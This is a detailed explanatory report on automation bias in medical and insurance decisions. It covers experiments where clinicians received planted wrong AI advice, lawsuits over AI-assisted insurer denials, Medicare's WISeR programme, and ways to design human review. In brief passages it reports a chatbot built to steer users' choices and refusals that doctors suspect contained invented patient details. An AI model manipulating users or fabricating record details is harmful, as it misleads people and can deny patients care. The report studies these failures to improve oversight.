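The nurses and the dermatologists also differed less than the headline figures suggest. The nurses' 50% covers all wrong recommendations, including those on cases they would have got wrong alone, while the resistance rate excludes such cases. Across all 1,115 cases with wrong advice, the dermatologists' final answer was wrong in 56%, but most of those answers had been wrong before they saw the advice. Without a record of their first answers, their results could easily have looked like strong automation bias.

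### Earlier experiments with medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the largest effects of wrong advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

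| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a test using only correct advice would have shown no advantage in experience. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong in over half of the cases. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. The equivalent in triage would be a junior nurse accepting an unnecessarily urgent level.

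Küper and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern, in which dermatologists with more years of practice trusted the AI less and were harder to mislead. They also adopted less of its correct advice. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained as much accuracy from the AI as those with less.

An AI can also give wrong advice by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the British health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers saw the same cases in both conditions, so harder cases can't explain the fall. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of errors. Still, it suggests that readers treat an unmarked image as partly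 cleared.

### Why the results cannot be combined

| Study | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Baseline | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | 3 of 6 cases | Other doctors, given unaltered advice | Scored 73.3%, against 84.9% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | About 1 in 8 answers | Their own first answers | Gave up 17 of 48 right answers |
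| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 cases | Their responses to correct advice | Accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 cases | Their own first answers | Gave up 82 of 569 right answers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 cases | Their readings with correct suggestions | Accuracy of 20% to 46%, against 80% to 82% |
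| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | 9 of 21 examinations | Their own first answers | No benefit from the AI's feedback |

An average of these results would have no clear meaning, because the baselines measure different things. The dermatologists' answers show how much the choice of baseline matters. Their final accuracy was 70.5% when the advice was correct and 43.9% when it was wrong, so a comparison like the one in the mammography experiment would put the effect of wrong advice at 26.5 percentage points.

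But even before they saw any advice, the dermatologists were about 16 points less accurate on the images the AI got wrong than on those it got right, because the images it got wrong were harder. Correct advice then raised their accuracy by 3 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. The harm from wrong advice is therefore 7 points compared with their unaided accuracy on the same images, or 26.5 points compared with their accuracy when the advice was correct.

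The mammography study did not include readings made without AI for comparison, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the difference it found may also reflect harder images or the benefit of correct suggestions. Neither is likely to explain a fall of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists, but how much was due to wrong advice alone is unknown. The trial in Pakistan avoids the problem of harder cases because both groups of doctors diagnosed the same six patients.

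### What changes outside the laboratory

In these experiments, between one in eight and just over half of the recommendations were wrong. Sánchez thinks the mammography experiment's error rate, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. But tools in use can also perform badly. He cites an evaluation of a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals, which found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

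A tool's error rate determines whether it helps on balance. In the dermatologists' study, each 100 pieces of correct advice led to about 3 more right answers, and each 100 pieces of wrong advice led to about 7 fewer. At those rates, a tool would stop improving accuracy once about 31% of its advice was wrong. If 5% was wrong, it would add between two and three right answers per 100 cases.

That calculation assumes that clinicians would treat advice the same way whatever the tool's error rate. They might not, since people have less reason to check a tool that is rarely wrong. A deployed tool could therefore mislead clinicians less often overall than these experimental systems, but each of its errors could be more likely to mislead them.

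Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Physicians working alone in the Chanda study correctly answered 73% of the questions the model got right but only 52% of those it got wrong, so the model tended to fail on questions that doctors also found hard. Researchers who plant an error in an easy case test whether doctors will abandon something they know, whereas a real system may more often be wrong when doctors have no firm view.

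A mistake in a study harms no patient and carries little risk of blame. Participants also have fewer ways to resolve a doubt than they would in practice. They can't repeat a measurement or ask the patient another question, and Chanda and colleagues told their participants not to consult colleagues or textbooks. In the nurse study, participants could only accept or reject the advice. Choudhury and colleagues contrast this with research in intensive care, where clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part, or waited.

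Those options could help clinicians catch errors they would miss in an experiment. But a real shift is much longer than a 20-minute online session, and a crowded waiting room leaves less time for each decision. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead nurses, doctors and radiographers, including very experienced ones, but they don't provide a rate that a hospital could use to predict its own errors.

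### Triage levels and eligibility decisions

None of these experiments had a nurse assign an acuity level, a telephone adviser direct a caller, or an insurance reviewer decide a request. Research on emergency nurses and AI triage has instead examined their attitudes. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments who had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the patient's complaint and recommends one of four levels. The survey examined what was associated with the nurses' intention to use the system, but not what they did when it recommended the wrong level.

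In the interview study *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, nurses recognised both the value and the risks of AI triage but were vague about their own responsibilities when using it. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* describes a pilot at a Jordanian hospital where nurses were concerned about automation bias. Stated attitudes are a weak guide to behaviour. Among the German dermatologists, stated trust in the AI explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice.

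Triage nurses might follow wrong advice more or less often than the clinicians in these experiments. A nurse can see the patient, which gives her better grounds for rejecting a wrong triage level, but she has little time. According to the interview study, the whole assessment takes three to five minutes in China, while the doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. An experiment on triage would also have to distinguish levels that are too low from levels that are too high, since a nurse might reject one kind of error and accept the other.

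An insurance reviewer's task is closer to the experiments, because she also decides from written material without meeting the patient. The dermatology study with citations is the nearest match, since some eligibility tools show a cited passage next to each criterion. For the patient with the hip fracture, the software might report that she cannot manage three hours of therapy a day and cite a ward note that she was tired after a session. The note is about the right patient and subject, but it does not establish that she fails the criterion. The reviewer would have to look beyond the citation to find the physiotherapist's letter saying that the patient can manage three hours.

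## Human sign-off on insurance coverage decisions

Suppose the reviewer trusts the citation and signs the refusal. American insurers generally need a qualified person's decision before they refuse care on medical grounds, and this insurer now has one. The refusal is wrong because the patient with the hip fracture met every criterion, but nobody can tell from the signature how the error happened.

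Three explanations are possible. The reviewer may have deferred to the software. Her employer may have pressed her to refuse requests, perhaps by setting a target that she would miss if she approved this one. Or the criteria or the data may have been wrong, so that a careful, independent reviewer would also have refused. This could happen if the physiotherapist's letter never reached the insurer, or if the policy's conditions were stricter than rehabilitation requires.

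An insurer could partly separate these explanations by giving the same file to an outside clinician who has not seen the software's finding. If she also refuses, the problem probably lies in the criteria or the data. If she approves, the first reviewer either missed something or noticed it but felt unable to act on it, and the insurer could tell which only by learning what that reviewer privately thought of the case. The explanations can also combine, as when software misreads a note and a hurried reviewer doesn't check it. They need different remedies, since extra time would help a reviewer who defers to the software but not one whose manager will discipline her for approving.

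### Bulk refusals at Cigna

Patients suing Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, allege that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. The figure appears in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. Insurers usually assess claims after treatment, so a refusal typically leaves the patient with a bill rather than without care.

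If doctors signed refusals at one a second, as alleged, they cannot have read the patients' records. A trained reviewer can take tens of minutes over the clinical part of a single request. Automation bias is a poor name for this, because the term describes someone who considers a case but trusts the software too much, and these doctors would have had no time to consider anything. The employer that designed the procedure would be responsible.

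Speed alone does not prove the refusals were wrong. A computer can correctly reject a claim in a fraction of a second if the plan excludes the service. The patients would have to prove separately that PxDx applied unsound rules.

The case has not reached trial. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

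An insurer can refuse claims in bulk without AI. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a US Department of Labor case against a large company that administers employers' health plans. The department alleged that the company automatically denied claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement with a compensation fund, without a court finding.

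### Predicted stays at UnitedHealth

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. Staff allegedly had to follow this prediction.

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealthcare in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. When the suit began, Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the complaint could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

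A model can predict lengths of stay accurately and still provide a poor rule for ending payment. If patients like Lokken stay 19 days on average, many of them stay longer, some for good medical reasons. An insurer that treats the average as a limit will refuse to cover necessary care for people who recover slowly, because of a fault in its criteria rather than in the model's predictions.

The reported staff targets suggest pressure rather than automation bias. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others. Either way, an employee could have followed a prediction they thought was wrong, which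 is not automation bias. The two are hard to tell apart in the results because both produce stays that match the prediction.

The courts have so far ruled on whether the case can proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must disclose. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims to continue, holding that federal law did not bar them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. By September 2026 the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent a wider class. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar suit. Commercial insurers have consistently said they do not use AI to deny prior authorization requests, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

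In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation of Medicare Advantage plans that went further than the courts have. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS disproportionately refused requests for care after a hospital stay, according to a summary by CEPR, a think tank that opposes extending prior authorization in Medicare. CEPR also says that UnitedHealthcare promoted the benefits of machine-assisted prior authorization in internal documents, and that in 2021 CVS began using an AI program to cover less of this care. Mondaq reports that the investigators argued the insurers were replacing medical judgement with "a calculation about financial gain".

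Congressional staff, not a court, made this finding, and it supports the pressure explanation at the level of company policy. High refusal rates alone could not establish that motive, since requests for rehabilitation might be weaker on average than other requests. The companies' internal documents are stronger evidence.

### What appeals can show

Social media posts about the UnitedHealth case give nH Predict an error rate of 90%. The number comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

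The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same weakness, though patients there appeal more often. Plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. At the appeal and success rates given earlier (about 12% and 82%), appeals at least partly reversed just under 10% of these refusals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from just under 10% to about 98%, depending on how many of the refusals that patients didn't appeal were also wrong. Appeal results can't narrow that range, because the appealed refusals are not a random sample.

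Doctors may appeal the cases they expect to win, but some patients give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford University policy brief (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), attributes the low number of appeals partly to letters that patients struggle to understand.

A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the original reviewer made a mistake. If the hospital sends a readable copy of the physiotherapist's letter, the insurer may reverse a refusal that was reasonable given the file it had before. Appeals can correct refusals caused by missing data, deference or pressure, and the overturn rate doesn't show how many were due to each.

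According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals of skilled-nursing stays ended in approval, and that the rate was 97% for those naviHealth had processed. Both rates suggest serious problems with the refusals that patients contested. The two-point difference is weak evidence about naviHealth's software, since almost every appeal succeeded either way and different kinds of patients may have appealed.

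To measure the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar requests that insurers reviewed with and without it. The Stanford researchers said no study has compared rates of denial or wrongful denial in this way, according to the Becker's article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. Insurers also have not disclosed how long their reviewers spend on the requests they deny, which would show whether others work at close to the speed alleged at Cigna.

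### How WISeR works

Far more is public about WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction programme, which extends AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare. It started in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists the six states involved and the company assigned to each by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

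| State | Company |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter |
| New Jersey | Genzeon |
| Ohio | Innovaccer |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health |
| Texas | Cohere Health |
| Washington | Virtix Health |

The programme covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It excludes emergency care and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. A doctor uploads the patient's records to a portal, and the company's software compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software can approve a request quickly, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. Doctors may treat patients without asking first, but the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

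CMS had reasons to choose these services. According to KFF figures cited by Financial Express, average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. These products accounted for 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR's services that year. Some refusals are therefore probably correct, and a higher refusal rate than elsewhere in Medicare would not be surprising.

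CMS pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews avert, whereas it covers the review costs of the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the share at up to 20%. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25% and reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

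CMS included two safeguards in the payment system. A company earns nothing from a refusal that is overturned on appeal, and low scores for accuracy and speed reduce its payments, though by only 5% to 10%, according to documents obtained by EFF.

In an invented example, a company receives 20% of the savings from refusing a $1,000 procedure, so it earns $200 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. If appeals reverse one refusal in ten, its average earnings from a refusal fall to $180, and a 10% penalty for low quality reduces them to $162. The company still earns more by refusing, although this leaves out its costs and the risk that CMS ends the contract.

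The incentive applies to the company, and any effect on the clinician who signs depends on how the company sets pay, workloads and targets. The published accounts of WISeR's records do not describe these, and they mention no target comparable to naviHealth's 1%.

CMS says licensed clinicians make all recommendations to refuse payment, using standard, evidence-based procedures. Humata's chief executive told KFF Health News, whose report CBS News published, that the company's software gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. Even by that account, the other 12% of well-supported requests have to wait. Cohere says its technology is "never used to deny care", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

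These assurances describe the approve-or-refer design discussed earlier. However, Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that WISeR's founding document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. Even if clinicians make every refusal, they may work for a company that profits from those refusals.

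### Delays and disputed refusals

CMS told doctors to expect an answer within 72 hours. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in April 2026, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously taken about two weeks to complete. The state's hospital association ran the survey, and a senator who wants to end WISeR published it.

Internal records support the complaints about delay. EFF sued CMS in March 2026 and that September published about 1,000 pages of CMS documents, including a report of one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. A month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was not fully tested. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

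Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced a second release on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The release added more than 800 pages. Hanson describes CMS's letters to four of the companies and the replies in that release.

| Letter | What CMS objected to | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, 6 February | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
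| Innovaccer, 20 February | The portal still did not work after an extension | None in the release |
| Zyter, 27 February | Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix, 17 March | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of denial raised questions | None in the release |

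CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan because it kept missing the 72-hour limit. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that CMS's findings concerned Virtix's operations, not the accuracy of its AI. A late decision can leave a patient in pain for weeks, but it does not show that a clinician accepted a wrong recommendation.

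There is less evidence about refusals. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for Virtix's decision on a steroid injection. Virtix refused the request, and getting approval took another four weeks. His case does not show whether a person or an AI system made the initial decision.

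Other refusals appear to contain factual errors. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that one refusal cited numbness as the reason, although he had documented four times that the patient had none. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that the software invented or garbled these details. The chief executive of Humata, which handles Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any such hallucinations. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that administers WISeR, did not address individual errors but said CMS appreciated feedback from doctors and would use it to help them understand the process.

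If Webb's account is right, the decision relied on wrong data that the clinician did not correct. The software may have misread the record and the clinician may have deferred to it, or the clinician may have misread the record on her own. To find out which happened, an investigator would need to see what was on the clinician's screen and which pages she opened.

Approval rates from Texas come closest to measuring how reviewers treat the software's output, but accounts of them conflict. According to EFF's lawsuit, as described in Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, the AI model approved 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after human review. If so, reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38), which is strong evidence that they did not routinely defer to it. But HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the 62% as the share approved on the doctor's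 first try. In that case, the later approvals might have come from doctors resubmitting requests with better paperwork, and would not show how independently the reviewers worked.

### Fewer procedures after WISeR began

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent estimate of WISeR's effect on care in a research letter in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used a difference-in-differences analysis (HealthDay, 2026). They measured how the use of WISeR's services changed in the six states between 2024–25 and the first half of 2026, then subtracted the change in the rest of the country over the same period to remove national trends, such as a general decline in spinal injections.

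| Service | Change per state per month | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | 109.6 fewer visits | −15.0% |
| Other covered services | 56.3 fewer visits | −19.5% |

TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that researchers found no significant change in services that did not need prior authorization. This makes it less likely that patients in the six states were seeing doctors less often for other reasons, so prior authorization probably caused most of the fall.

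The data count treatments, not patients who needed them, so they can't show whether the missing care was wasteful. The count falls both when a clinician correctly refuses a worthless procedure and when a doctor stops requesting a useful one because of the paperwork. Some treatments may only have been delayed, since the study period coincided with the worst backlogs. Some patients may also go to other states for treatment. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma farmer who had received quarterly injections for years, told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for them.

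The letter also does not separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization. WISeR introduced both at the same time, and the comparison states had neither for these services in traditional Medicare. Prior authorization by fax and human reviewers might have reduced visits just as much.

CMS has some evidence that prior authorization need not harm patients. In its Federal Register notice of WISeR (2025), it cited an earlier programme for scheduled, non-emergency ambulance journeys, in which refusals led to no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. These are reasonable outcomes to check for patients who need transport to dialysis, for example, but they would mostly miss the pain caused by a delayed spinal injection.

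The Senate voted 50–46 in July 2026 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, and the programme continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. A CMS planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services the agency might add. Delays in those services could do more serious harm.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

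Under American law, the requirements for human review of refusals depend on who provides the coverage, as KFF's survey of the rules shows.

| Coverage | Requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A health professional must review refusals on medical grounds, and plans may not use software that ignores individual circumstances | Plans need no process to ensure that they comply |
| WISeR | A licensed clinician must recommend each refusal | The clinician's company earns money from refusals |
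| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with appropriate expertise must decide on refusals | The federal rules do not address AI |
| Employers' self-funded plans | Claims must receive a "full and fair" review | Regulators have not explained what this means for AI |
| State-regulated insurance | Some states require a licensed professional to issue refusals | Many of these laws may not reach administrative refusals |

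(The gap for Medicare Advantage comes from Mello and colleagues.)

Most workers with insurance from an employer are in self-funded plans, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules. A state's strict rules on AI may therefore not protect patients in these plans.

Some states require more than a signature. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" can refuse coverage on medical grounds, and insurers cannot rely solely on an automated process. Alabama requires decisions that use AI to reflect the patient's own clinical history, California requires periodic checks of a tool's accuracy, and Texas allows its insurance commissioner to inspect the systems. The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override state AI laws the administration considers cumbersome but keep general consumer protections. KFF considers it unclear whether the insurance rules would survive.

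Most of these rules concern who makes the decision and what it must take into account. The rules KFF describes set no minimum time for reading a file. A doctor who spends a few seconds on each case could comply, at least formally, with a ban on relying "solely" on automation. A duty to consider individual circumstances is stricter, but hard to enforce if nobody records what the reviewer read.

The rules also leave the reviewer's independence largely undefined. They require professional qualifications, but a qualified employee can still have a quota, a bonus or a manager who questions her approvals. Mello and colleagues report concerns that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations in order to cut costs, and note that insurers already had such goals before adopting AI.

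The information given to the reviewer also matters. An insurer can comply with a requirement for human review by giving the reviewer a short AI summary with a recommendation to refuse, even if the summary omits relevant evidence such as a physiotherapist's letter. Mello and colleagues propose requiring insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to refuse. They accept that this would save less time.

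## Designing human review so that it catches errors

Mello and colleagues propose withholding AI-written summaries and recommendations to refuse from reviewers. This protects reviewers' judgement but also deprives them of any help the material could have given. Most other remedies keep the advice but change when it appears, what appears beside it, or what reviewers must do before accepting it.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

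In one simple design, the nurse enters an urgency level before the software displays its own, so the software's advice can't anchor her first answer. She then keeps or changes that answer. The department also gets a record of first answers, which it needs to calculate how often nurses adopt correct advice and resist wrong advice.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who answered before seeing an AI's analysis with physicians who saw the analysis first. The trial gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Forty-three wrote their own answers, then pasted them into the software with the case. The other 27 started with the software's analysis. The software could also show the physician's answers beside its own and criticise each diagnosis.

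| Workflow | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own first answers, without AI | 75% | |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% | 11 min 28 s |
| AI first | 85% | 10 min 31 s |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better.

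That result may not count against recording a judgement first, because the AI was more accurate than the physicians and anchoring on it would raise their average score. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, so their trial provides little evidence on whether answering first protects physicians when the advice is wrong. After seeing the advice, physicians who answered first scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lower in 12.

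The trial also found that the software anchored on the physicians' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the software's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had already read the physician's answers, but in only 3% where it had not. The answers sometimes influenced the software even when it was instructed to disregard them. A physician may take the software's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects her own answers. Developers can prevent this by making the software finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's answer. A risk model that never uses the nurse's level as an input doesn't have this problem.

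A drawback of committing to an answer is that a nurse who has entered level 3 might defend it when the tool correctly suggests level 2, much as the dermatology physicians kept 61 wrong answers despite correct advice. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates anchoring from confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for a conclusion one already holds. A delay, or a request for several possible diagnoses, may reduce anchoring, but countering confirmation bias often requires a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured answer.

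Answering first takes little extra time if the reviewer would have formed a view anyway. In the trial, it added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the procedure. Patients may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a consultation were warier of a doctor who used AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor made an independent assessment before consulting it.

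### Prompts that slow acceptance

Asking for a first answer is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person think it through. The idea is older than AI advice: hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose, and a doctor may have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

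Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestion, using 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also saw the AI's confidence when it was low.

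The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than the immediate explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a hospital that chose a screen based on which one nurses liked could pick the least protective one. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so their effect might vary between colleagues on the same shift.

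Choosing ingredients is very different from triage, and the evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results for forcing strategies used without AI. A checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, but in another study, training students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption can also increase mental load and worsen performance.

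Making advice harder to use is not enough to make a person think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which were meant to make people work out the rest. Participants found shortest paths through a network in one experiment and corrected spelling and grammar in another. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it further. In both tasks, a person can check an answer from the explanation alone. A cited passage in a patient's record may not be enough to check an answer, as Chanda and colleagues' results with citations showed.

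### Showing when the advice is doubtful

A prompt on every case takes reviewers' time even when the advice is right. A warning that appears only on doubtful cases would focus their effort where the software is most likely to fail.

Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in their second trial. As in their first, doctors trained to use language models diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. This time, all 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, beside each recommendation, a confidence rating with a red, orange or green light.

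To set the light, the researchers had three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation and took the average. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange in between. If the usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and turn the light red.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or almost twice the estimate. This gain is an average over all six cases, and it does not show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, used more of the correct advice, or both. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it would be about 15 points on those.

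Wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points in the group's earlier trial, but that figure can't be used to conclude that the signals undo half of the damage. The earlier trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, whereas everyone in the second trial received the same mixture of both. The trials also used different versions of ChatGPT.

The light may have looked more useful than it would be in a hospital because the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT-5.1's text themselves. One of the three models that rated the recommendations was GPT-5.1, the model underlying ChatGPT-5.1. It could plausibly detect an inserted error but would have more trouble detecting its own mistakes. The other two models might make some of the same mistakes because they were trained on similar material. A green light on such a mistake would encourage the physician to accept it.

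The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the accuracy figure helped. In a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance, stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Information about how the AI had done on earlier cases similar to the current one did help, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants who decided better did not report understanding the system any better.

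A triage tool with an overall accuracy of 92% might, to use invented figures, have been right for only 14 of the last 20 patients over 70 who complained of weakness. The nurse would learn more about the 74-year-old man from that result than from the 92%. But 14 correct results out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A broader group, such as everyone over 70, would give a more precise figure but resemble him less. The hospital must also find out whether the tool was right about each earlier patient, which means following up people it rated as low-risk.

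### Requiring reasons for acceptance as well as override

If a nurse can accept a suggested triage level with one click but must type a reason to override it, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing, and only overrides leave a written explanation that a manager might question. Requiring a reason in either case removes both differences.

Reviewers' reasons may also show whether they agreed with the AI after careful thought or deferred to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and explained any changes to their own. They sometimes changed a classification because the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A department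 could learn from such answers, although people don't always know why they changed their minds.

Evidence that writing a reason prevents errors is weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Participants without protection went along with it 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of each attempt reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, there was no detectable benefit over no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the choices had no real consequences.

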